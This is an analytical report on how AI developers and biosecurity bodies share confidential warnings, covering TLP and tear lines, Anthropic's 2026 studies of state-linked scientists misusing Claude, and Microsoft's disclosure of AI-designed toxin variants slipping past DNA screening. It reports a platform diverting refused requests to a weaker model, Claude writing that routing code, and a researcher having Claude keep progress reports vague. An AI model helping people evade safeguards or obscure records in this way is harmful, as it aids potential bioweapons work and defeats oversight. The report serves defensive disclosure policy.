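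Some organisations also bind their members by contract. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* require members of this information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for financial firms to store and destroy restricted material securely, and to keep observing the limits on AMBER and RED material after they leave. Unlabelled material counts as AMBER, whereas under CISA's guide unlabelled spoken remarks count as CLEAR. FS-ISAC's default would suit biological warnings better, because a speaker who forgot to mention a label would not release the information to everyone.

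### Originator control and tear lines

Intelligence agencies have a stricter rule called originator control. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out the US version in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. A recipient may share controlled intelligence within its own organisation and with certain offices above and below it. To share it with anyone else, the recipient needs advance permission from the agency that supplied it.

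Under originator control, recipients also need permission before they take investigative, operational or legal action based on the intelligence. This is much stricter than TLP. CISA's guide lets the holder of an AMBER+STRICT message use it to protect outside organisations, as long as the holder does not show them the message.

The extra restriction protects sources, because an arrest can reveal that someone was listening. AI developers can face a similar problem. If one company is watching an account to learn what its owner intends, and a second company bans the same person, that person may realise they have been noticed.

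Agencies use tear lines to share the substance of intelligence that originator control would otherwise make nearly useless to police forces and companies. A tear line is a mark in a classified report, and the text below it is a version for readers with less clearance or none. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires most threat reports under originator control to include such a version. This version can leave out anything that identifies a source or reveals an operation, but its facts and judgements must be consistent with the full report. A developer following the same principle could be vague in public, but it couldn't call a gap minor in public while telling officials that it was serious.

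The directive is stricter about unevaluated reports that identify specific American targets or methods of attack. These must carry an unclassified tear line stating how credible the source is. The agency writes "potentially credible" if it has grounds to believe the source and "undetermined" if it knows too little to judge. It must also tell recipients if its assessment changes later. Such a rating would help with biological warnings, since a company can reasonably run a quick check on weak evidence but wait for stronger evidence before making a disruptive change.

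Tear lines also save time, because the people who know the secret write the shareable version when they issue the report. A police force then doesn't have to wait for someone to edit the report during an emergency. A proposed fusion centre for AI threats would also use tear lines.

### One finding in four versions

An invented example shows how the tiers and labels can work together. A developer testing an unreleased model finds that it helps with "class K", a fictional class of laboratory tasks that its safeguards should block. The model helps in 18 of 50 tests, and two outside biologists judge that the help would be useful to someone with basic training.

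The developer would publish this after repairing the safeguard:

> Before release, we found that one of our model's biological safeguards covered less than it should have. We fixed the gap, retested the model, and informed other developers and the government.

Customers and journalists can ask who checked the repair, and legislators can see that such gaps occur. The sentence doesn't reveal which tasks the safeguard missed. A hostile reader might still guess that rival models have the same gap, so the developer should give its rivals time to check before it publishes.

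Rival developers need a warning that they can act on straight away:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. This message is for safeguards and biosecurity staff. Our unreleased model gave substantial help with class K in 18 of 50 tests. Two outside biologists judged the help useful to someone with basic training. We have moderate confidence in this. Please test your released models on class K this week and tell us what you find. You may share this message with CAISI. To share it with anyone else, call our duty officer, who will answer within 24 hours.

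A rival can write its own class K tests, check whether its filters recognise such requests and search for accounts that make them. It can't reproduce the sender's exact fault, but these steps don't require that. The Forum's staff could hide which company has the unreleased model by removing the sender's name, as FS-ISAC does by default with its alerts, but in a group of six companies the others might guess it.

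A few specialists, including officials with access to classified information, would receive an annex:

> TLP:RED. This annex is for the four people named above. It lists the tasks we used, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials, and gives the biologists' scores, their reasons and the points on which they disagreed. We do not know how well success with the stand-ins predicts success in dangerous work. You may tell your organisation how urgent you think the problem is, but not your reasons.

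These readers can judge whether the help matters in practice. An official might know that class K is the hardest step in a weapons project, or that it makes almost no difference. Without the last sentence of the annex, RED would stop the specialists from telling even their own colleagues to hurry.

The exact requests, the model's answers and the details of how the safeguard works stay private. The repair team uses them to reproduce the fault and confirm that the fix works. Under the Forum's tiers, the developer could also show them to a national security agency that needed them for a decision.

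None of the four versions would help a DNA manufacturer much, because it couldn't tell from "class K" which orders to examine. It would need a version written for its own screening staff. Microsoft offered tiered access to its data when it disclosed a gap in DNA order screening.

### Vague warnings and combined clues

If the developer's lawyers cut the warning to rivals down to "some models may give unsafe help with biology", recipients would learn nothing new and have no reason to act. To prevent such low-value noise, the Frontier Model Forum proposes deciding in advance who needs which kind of information and designating someone to receive it and act on it.

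ODNI's directive on tear lines offers another remedy by letting the reader help with the wording. An agency that needs a tear line can propose text for a particular use, and the originator has to consider ways to accommodate the request. A rival developer could similarly ask whether to check its chatbot or its coding agent first, and the sender could answer with one word without revealing anything about the fault.

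More detail brings the opposite problem, because an outsider can combine several versions that each look harmless. Suppose the public sentence could refer to any of 64 classes of task, including class K, and a later interview rules out three quarters of them, leaving 16. A new filter listed in a rival's release notes rules out three quarters of those, leaving four, and a redacted sample question in a conference talk leaves only class K. Each of the three clues alone would have left 16 possibilities. Real clues often overlap, so they usually narrow the search more slowly, but the person who approves each text may never see the others.

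Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to a puzzle, in which each piece becomes more dangerous as more of the others become known. A reviewer therefore has to compare a new text with everything already public, including other companies' releases. American agencies face a related problem when a terrorism report involves several agencies' sensitive sources. The National Counterterrorism Center can then call a meeting to agree on the wording of the tear line and its distribution.

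The Forum could do the same by agreeing on one public text with every member affected by a warning. The companies would release fewer clues, but negotiations might take days and produce a sentence too cautious to inform the public. It makes more sense to send the confidential warning immediately and negotiate only the public text.

### Broken labels and slow permission

Some recipients break a label's rules by accident. Under FS-ISAC's rules, a member may show AMBER material to a service provider that has a contractual duty of confidentiality, but under CISA's guide, an organisation should get the sender's permission before showing such material to its cybersecurity provider. An employee who moves between the two systems could easily confuse the two rules. Stating the permitted readers in plain words, as in the class K warning, prevents most of this confusion.

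Deliberate breaches are harder to prevent. Membership contracts provide some deterrence. Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions*, which govern a sharing centre for the health sector, require members to follow TLP to remain in good standing, and the centre can expel a rule-breaking member without a refund. But the same terms cap a member's total liability at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, which could be trivial compared with the harm from a leaked warning about biological weapons. A channel that demanded full compensation, though, might recruit few members.

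Microsoft responded to the suspected SharePoint leak through contracts and changes to what it sends. A spokesperson told Windows Central that the company reviews participants in its early-warning programme and suspends or removes those that break their contracts, which prohibit taking part in attacks. Firms under the new restrictions now receive their general written descriptions only when Microsoft releases the patch, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). A leak from those firms would therefore help attackers much less, but the firms also lose the time they had to prepare defences for their customers.

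A channel for biological warnings could copy the reduction in detail more easily than the delay. There may be no patch date to wait for, and a developer that learns of a dangerous capability only after its rivals have dealt with it will have been exposed in the meantime. Sending every recipient a short warning at once, and the annex only to those with a good record, would avoid most of that exposure.

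Originator control can also make a warning arrive too late to help, because recipients must get permission before sharing it. To limit the delay, ODNI's guidance gives originators three days to review a request to share their intelligence, or generally up to seven if they explain why they need longer. The limit falls to 24 hours when someone needs to act immediately, for example to make an arrest. If there is an imminent threat to life and the requester needs an answer in under eight hours, it treats the case as an emergency under the executive order on classified information. Originators must justify refusals in writing, and the requesting agency can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

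The guidance also encourages originators to approve further recipients in advance and list them at the start of the document. This works better for urgent warnings, because even a 24-hour deadline can be too long if a suspicious DNA order is due to ship that afternoon.

Under TLP, a recipient must ask the sender for permission, but the sender has no equivalent deadline for replying. An agency that wanted to warn a DNA manufacturer on a Friday evening might hear nothing until Monday. The class K warning reduces this risk because its sender approves one agency in advance and promises an answer within 24 hours. A sender could go further and let recipients pass on a prepared, less detailed version if nobody answers in time. The sender would keep control of the sensitive details, and the manufacturer would at least know to hold the order.

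## Anthropic's 2026 warnings about biological misuse of Claude

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five studies of scientists who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Months earlier, it had privately warned other AI companies and government authorities about at least one of the cases. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

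Anthropic concludes that state actors of concern are pursuing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it does not think the cases show that an attack aided by Claude is imminent.

### The five studies

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in certain regions, and in all five studies the researchers got round that restriction.

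- Researchers sought help with a grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute.
- A researcher spent weeks planning and analysing experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.
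- A customer of a company reselling access to Claude had the Opus 5 model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, disable immune defences.
- A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones. The stated aim was medicines such as painkillers, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse.
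- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep its progress reports vague about which biological agents were involved.

Anthropic's automatic biological filter blocked the chikungunya application and confined the bird flu researcher to weaker models, but it let most of the other work through. Anthropic had built the filter mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas the venom and toxin researchers were experts designing new compounds that might become medicines. The orthopoxvirus application passed because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

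Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the safest way to offer advanced biological help is to verify who the users are. A warning that only recommended better filters would therefore have done little for a rival facing the last three researchers. The rival would have needed information about the accounts or the institutions behind them, which is also the information most likely to harm an innocent scientist if shared.

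### From a blocked request to a public report

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with the grant application. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. Many were virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers, and had arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

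When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. It also shared its findings with "affected AI labs and government authorities" but has not named them.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities, and it changed the service to send biology requests to models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this change. The chikungunya research also moved forward, and Claude helped edit its written results. NBC News, quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic had blocked all of these researchers' attempts, which was true of the original application but not of the later editing.

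Anthropic told the public in September, more than three months after the private notice. At that point it was still finding and banning accounts connected with the platform.

A little arithmetic shows why Anthropic's refusals protected so little on their own. Suppose Claude refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time, and a competitor's model refuses it 50 per cent of the time, independently. Someone who tries both models gets an answer unless both refuse, so the chance of an answer is

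1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55 per cent.

If Anthropic raises Claude's refusal rate to 99 per cent, the chance falls only to 50.5 per cent. If the competitor raises its rate to 90 per cent instead, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, because most models will reject a blatant request. But once one company has strong safeguards, further protection has to come mostly from the others.

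The platform's automatic switching made the problem worse because its users didn't have to try a second model themselves. The competitor received the requests that Claude would have refused but didn't know they were unusual, and each might have looked like a routine question from a virologist. A one-line notice that a platform was diverting such requests would have given the competitor a reason to examine them all together.

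The effect of the notice depends on which model was receiving the requests. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not identify the model or say whether it answered the requests. The model's developer could close the accounts if it ran the model on its own servers, but not if the platform was using a downloaded copy.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic says it withheld the institutions, countries, and specific biological agents and techniques because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It did name chikungunya, bird flu and the orthopoxvirus family, so "specific agents" may refer to particular strains and to the toxins in the last study.

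The names probably create little danger, since all three are well-known threats to public health. A passage on why one of the viruses might suit an attacker is harder to justify, because another developer doesn't need it to protect a model and such pointers can create an attention hazard.

Anthropic disclosed more about other cases in the report. It named the countries behind six conventional weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It disclosed even more about a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to impersonate people.

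| | Biological studies | Fake dating apps |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Withheld | China |
| Organisation or product | Withheld | App names published |
| Technical indicators | None | Web domains, a network address and app identifiers |
| Private notice to other AI companies | Described in the chikungunya study | Yes |
| Other private recipients | Government authorities | Apple and Google |

There are good reasons for the difference. The dating apps' web addresses belonged to a fraudulent business, so publishing them harmed nobody else. An address from the biological studies might lead to a working scientist or to a reseller with many customers. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus study served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, so publishing an indicator for that account would have cast suspicion on all of them.

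The case for protecting the chikungunya platform's operator is weaker, because it ran a service for evading access controls and resumed it after a ban. Publishing its technical details would have been closer to exposing the dating apps than to naming a virologist. One objection to publishing them is that they might have revealed which laboratories were customers. Another is that they were probably useless by September, because the operator replaced its accounts so quickly. They would have been most valuable if shared privately in May.

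Anthropic declined to tell NBC News where the researchers were based, but Common Dreams notes that Anthropic's terms exclude only a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia. Readers can therefore narrow the location to a short list of countries. Withholding the location still protects individual scientists, but every virologist in those countries may come under some suspicion.

### What rivals could do with the public version alone

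A developer that knew only the published studies could still improve its defences. It could look for resellers that serve many life scientists, check whether banned operators have returned, and test its older models. The bird flu researcher used only weaker Claude models, moving to a second when Anthropic retired the first, and many companies still sell such models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic also recommends checking users' institutions and keeping enough data to detect misuse, and says other companies have taken similar steps for their most advanced biological tools.

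The same developer could not use the public text to search for the people in the studies, or even to tell whether the competitor's model that received the refused requests was its own. With a network address or a description of the account pattern, its security staff might find a match in their records within minutes.

Anthropic's private notice presumably filled this gap for the "affected" companies, which seems to mean those whose models the platform had already used. The operator then went looking for more permissive models, so the next company to receive its traffic may have been one that Anthropic had no reason to notify in May. It would be safer to warn every developer whose model could serve as a substitute. Most of them would need only a short description of the platform's behaviour, without scientists' names or biological details.

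Anthropic describes a private notice to other developers only in the chikungunya study. In the other four, it reports banning users and improving its own safeguards. Its general statement that it shared intelligence "where appropriate" may also cover those four cases. The bird flu case was a strong candidate for a wider warning because the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude and probably had access to samples of the virus. Someone that committed to the work could be expected to try another company after a ban.

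### The 30-day sweep and the risk to innocent scientists

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that the company did not identify the projects or say how many had this potential.

The sweep started from institutions, so its results suggest that an institutional link is weak evidence of dangerous work. A rival developer that banned everyone with such a link would mostly shut out civilian scientists.

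When companies share suspicions about a group like this, most of the efforts they report may be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the 35 efforts serves a weapons programme, and that reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of flagging it and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 34. On average they would flag 0.9 dangerous efforts and 6.8 innocent ones, so only about 12 per cent of the flagged efforts would be dangerous.

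If other developers copy the resulting bans, about seven innocent groups lose access to several leading models instead of one. If a second company instead reviews its own evidence, with the same accuracy, and bans a group only if it agrees, the expected number of innocent groups it bans falls to about 1.4, and the dangerous share of those it bans rises to about 37 per cent. But its chance of missing the weapons project also rises, from 10 to 19 per cent. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because two companies looking at the same ambiguous grant application will often make the same mistake. Even so, a shared warning does less damage when recipients investigate for themselves.

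A scientist named in a private warning is in some ways worse off than one accused in public, because they can't correct an error they never hear about. A company might close their account without explanation, and an official might quietly advise against a visa or a collaboration. Anthropic also observes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude that are valuable for defence, and a scientist's own government might punish them if it learned of this.

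A sender can limit these harms by separating what it knows from what it suspects. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin studies for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous. In a message to rivals, Anthropic could give that reason for the bans and add that it did not know the purpose of the research. Without the second statement, a recipient might assume Anthropic had established that the research was meant for weapons.

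A scientist's sincerity is not a good enough reason to clear a project. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A warning about a project can therefore be correct even when the user has not knowingly done anything wrong.

Warnings can also hinder legitimate researchers they don't name. Sørensen writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's recent limits on biological work have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists. If warnings lead other developers to adopt the same limits, those people will have fewer alternatives.

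### Disagreement over what the cases mean

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable. He argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited weapons, so their scientists should not have such tools.

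Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed the report in advance. She considered it real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found such work at a military institution concerning.

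Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz accepted that covert access can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it may also mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

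On the published evidence, Koblentz has the better argument. Anyone in an excluded region has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it is weak evidence of their purpose. The toxin researcher's request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, because a regional ban doesn't explain it, but researchers on a state programme might have ordinary reasons for discretion. Weber's proposal to verify users could still be sensible even if these scientists weren't developing weapons.

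To settle such a case, Koblentz would examine the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An AI company has only some of this information. An intelligence agency may have much more, but it can't use it to assess a report that doesn't name the institution. This is the strongest reason for giving an agency identifying details that would be unfair to publish or send to a competitor.

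Some press coverage dropped Anthropic's caveats. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, presented weapons development as fact in the headline. The headline of Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) described those actors as "plotting virus experiments", although the article explained that Anthropic was not alleging an intent to make weapons. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all of the roughly 35 research efforts as involving potentially concerning activity, though Anthropic had called most ordinary civilian science.

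These distortions appeared within about a day, even though the journalists had the full text with its caveats. A private warning may be only a few lines long and pass through several organisations whose staff cannot check the original. Its main sentence should therefore state the uncertainty, because someone summarising the message is less likely to drop it there.

Other critics doubted the report itself. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them uncritically. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to appear vigilant. It was planning to go public that autumn, and it published the report two days after a researcher announced his resignation over the company's conduct, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*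 (2026).

The complaint about verification is fair. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, and reading a report before its release, as Weber and Monarez did, does not amount to auditing its evidence. But simple self-promotion is a less convincing explanation because Anthropic disclosed details that are awkward for it, including that a banned operator had returned within days and that Claude had helped build the system for diverting requests.

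Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He was more troubled that Anthropic had done so voluntarily and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security, Gounder reports. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also objected to relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, according to Common Dreams.

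That week, China's foreign ministry responded to a related warning from Anthropic, an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. On 14 September, a ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The reply did not concern the biological studies, but it suggests that an American company would find it hard to have a biological warning accepted in China while campaigning to limit Chinese AI.

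Some of the evidence could be checked without exposing any scientist. The competitor whose model received the diverted requests should have its own records of them, unless the platform was running a downloaded copy of the model. That company could publicly confirm that it received Anthropic's notice, found matching activity and acted on it, without naming the platform or its customers.

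## Microsoft's confidential disclosure of a gap in DNA order screening

In October 2023 two Microsoft scientists found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of a toxin that DNA manufacturers' security checks missed. They told a few companies and officials in confidence, worked with them to repair the checks, and told the rest of the industry roughly nine months later. Anthropic has not named the companies that received its notice about the chikungunya platform, but several recipients of Microsoft's warning have described what they received and what they did with it.

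### How DNA manufacturers check orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Before making the DNA, the company uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches for further review. It also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate and the stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

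Many companies coordinate these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members otherwise compete with each other. Its chair, James Diggans, says it has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Diggans, who also runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, discussed the case on a Microsoft Research podcast.

Screening is a good place to stop misuse because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Screening also works regardless of which AI tool produced the design.

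### What the study measured

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, published the full study with ten colleagues in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The work is often called the Paraphrase Project. The team used openly available AI tools to generate 76,080 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and four developers of screening software ran the variants through their products, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Of the 72 proteins, 62 were toxins, most already under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten came from viruses.

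Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original forms but missed many of the variants. Performance differed widely between tools. After the repair, about 3 per cent of the potentially dangerous variants still got through, according to AIChE.

The team was most concerned with the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original protein. Manufacturers most need to catch these, since a variant that doesn't work is harmless.

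Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that laboratory work would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. NIST, the US standards institute, has since tested the activity of some AI-generated variants.

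*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins. The laboratory study suggested that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both still work and get past the repaired screening. The result is weaker evidence about the screening in use in 2023, which was easier to get past.

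The original gap may therefore have been less dangerous than it looked, as with the supposedly new botulinum toxin of 2013. But the toxin's discoverers withheld data that others needed to develop a treatment, whereas Microsoft gave its data to the people who could repair the gap. The repair was also quick, so it made sense not to wait for proof that the variants worked.

### From two companies to the whole industry

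Horvitz was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. For this first test, Wittmann generated thousands of variants of one well-known toxin. Microsoft then asked the leaders of two DNA manufacturers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), whether their screening would catch the variants. The screening caught almost none of them. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) put the share that got through at up to 100 per cent.

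In *AI and Synthetic Biology*, Clore gives a matching account from inside IDT, in which two screening tools were tested first and more companies were brought in later. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that four companies took part from the start. This may be a confusion with the four tools in the larger study.

Horvitz also showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. Greg McKelvey, whom The Tech identifies as the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz told Microsoft Research that a biosecurity lead at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't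 yet know about and so haven't had time to prepare for.

The disclosure then reached people who could build a fix, including Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Beal ran 10,000 variants through the company's product and found that it caught almost none of them.

Beal also asked the group whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Beal compared such people to guests already in a room, whom it is pointless to shut out, but said that was no reason to leave the door open for everyone else.

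This is a good test of whether telling someone adds danger, but it doesn't show whether telling them helps. A skilled protein designer with no role in screening could repeat the experiment but couldn't fix anything, so telling them would add some risk of a leak for no benefit. In practice the group seems to have been stricter. The project's twelve contributors came from Microsoft and seven other organisations, most of which make DNA or develop screening software.

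Wittmann told Microsoft Research that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. That patch might have worked only for the one toxin, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins and kept improving the software. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* puts the length of this discreet phase at ten months.

In about July 2024, once the team was confident in the repairs, it told the IGSC's members about the gap. They received details of the patch and learned where to get the updated software. Diggans recalled that members were grateful, and comforted that the group had kept the matter quiet until it knew what to do.

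The team brought in the larger group only after the repair was ready, so that a leak would do less harm by the time it became more likely. If each outside organisation had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 7 per cent with the seven organisations in the project and about 33 per cent with 40.

The public learned of the gap in December 2024, when the team released an early version of the paper with many details left out. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a two-year confidential project, but the gap's existence was secret for only about fourteen months, and after that the team was protecting the details.

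Microsoft says the patches have been adopted globally, but it hasn't said how many companies installed them. The IGSC could reach its own members but couldn't make other manufacturers update their software or screen at all. Screening was voluntary when the study came out, and some companies were selling benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

Screening can still be useful if some providers don't do it. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial providers need to screen their orders to reduce risk meaningfully, provided would-be attackers can't tell which ones do.

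### What the team borrowed from software security

The team modelled its response on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way to handle a serious software flaw. The person who finds the flaw privately tells the software's maker, who prepares a patch, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. If several products share the flaw, a coordinator such as a computer emergency response team (CERT) can help their makers release patches together, because a company that announced its repair first could expose the other companies' customers.

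Horvitz took advice from Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft's security division, and set up a CERT-style group to address the screening gap. Microsoft's scientists acted as attackers and generated variants, which gave the software developers working examples to test each repair against. After the developers adjusted their tools, the scientists tested the new versions.

The analogy with software has limits. Microsoft acknowledges that the team was looking for weaknesses and had no active breach to stop. Software researchers also often publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days, even if the company has done nothing. The threat of publication puts pressure on slow companies, but threatening to publish an unrepaired biological weakness would be reckless. Microsoft didn't need such a threat, because Twist and IDT wanted to help.

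A bigger difference is that a software patch can close a flaw completely, whereas these patches only raised the share of variants that screening caught. Some information about the gap would still help an attacker after every company had updated its software, so the usual rule of publishing once the patch is out wasn't enough to decide what the scientific paper should contain.

### Access through IBBIS

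Deciding what to publish took far longer than repairing the software. Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what it could include and how to release it. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could check the work and build defences, while others thought the possible consequences were so severe that the team should share nothing.

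The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech, and peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive material the team had left out.

The team's solution was to publish the paper and have the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, control access to the most sensitive material. IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, had co-authored the paper. To decide what to restrict, the team asked whether each item would give someone planning harm an easier path than working from scratch with public tools. They judged that much of what they had left out of the 2024 version would not, and included it in the published paper.

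The restricted material falls into three tiers, in increasing order of concern:

- the sequences of the AI-generated variants
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools caught
- the software that the team used in the study

Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they get access. Microsoft says these agreements are tailored, but it doesn't give separate eligibility rules for each tier in its description.

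The committee is meant to approve most applicants. Alexanian told Microsoft Research that people at a recognisable institution who have a reason for wanting the data shouldn't find it hard to meet the requirements, and that those without an affiliation can explain why they have none. The process is partly based on the customer checks that DNA manufacturers already make. Anyone IBBIS turns down receives a list of reasons and can dispute them, whereas a scientist banned by an AI company after a confidential warning can't expect the same.

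Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, modelled on the fund behind a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The rules allow IBBIS to release material when it no longer poses a risk, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Reporting tiers and audience labels usually leave decisions about access to the sender, but access under this scheme does not depend on the researchers who wrote the paper staying involved.

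### Objections to the arrangement

Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, objected that the need for secrecy was further evidence that fixes like this one are fragile. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), he noted that the authors had withheld their software so that others couldn't use it to get round the new restrictions.

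Valencia is right that the repair is incomplete, and the authors don't claim it is complete. But they withheld the software mainly because it would save an attacker work, much as a security researcher might publish a flaw without the code to exploit it. Valencia's objection applies better to the second tier. A record of what each tool missed is useful to an attacker only while the tools still miss it, so restricting that record does protect a known weakness.

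Other scientists worry that security will become an excuse for secrecy. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, argued that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage the use of biosecurity as a reason not to share new methods. They wrote this well before the IBBIS scheme existed, but David Baker had helped to organise the workshop for which Horvitz prepared the first test. The scheme only partly fits their principle, because qualified researchers can get the software but must ask for it, and a small committee decides who qualifies.

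IBBIS could address some of this concern by publishing how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long decisions take. A scheme designed to admit most legitimate researchers could still discourage them if decisions took months.

There is also a case against publishing at all once the manufacturers had the patch. Publication alerted people who hadn't thought of it that AI could help them get past screening, and confirmed that a small share of variants still got through. But the design tools were already public, so a capable person could have found the gap independently. Companies outside the IGSC also needed to know about it, and members had had the patch for about fifteen months when the full paper appeared.

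Alexanian gave another reason to publish. People working on the responsible use of protein design found this paper more convincing than many others they had read about AI and biosecurity, because it had measurements. The others contained little data, often because their authors feared information hazards. A few years earlier, researchers who had used an AI tool to design thousands of likely nerve agents published a warning but withheld the chemical structures. Withholding them was safer, but it gave other scientists little to test.

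Michigan Public reported that David Relman of Stanford University praised the Microsoft study but said it "leaves us dangling" about what to do next. Casadevall asked which vulnerabilities nobody had found yet. Both comments suggest that a single successful disclosure won't be enough, though neither is a reason to have kept this vulnerability quiet.

### Further tests in 2026

Diggans wanted someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. In July 2026, nine months after publication, Wittmann and most of the same team reported a follow-up in which they gave the four patched screening tools a harder version of the original test. Two performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better.

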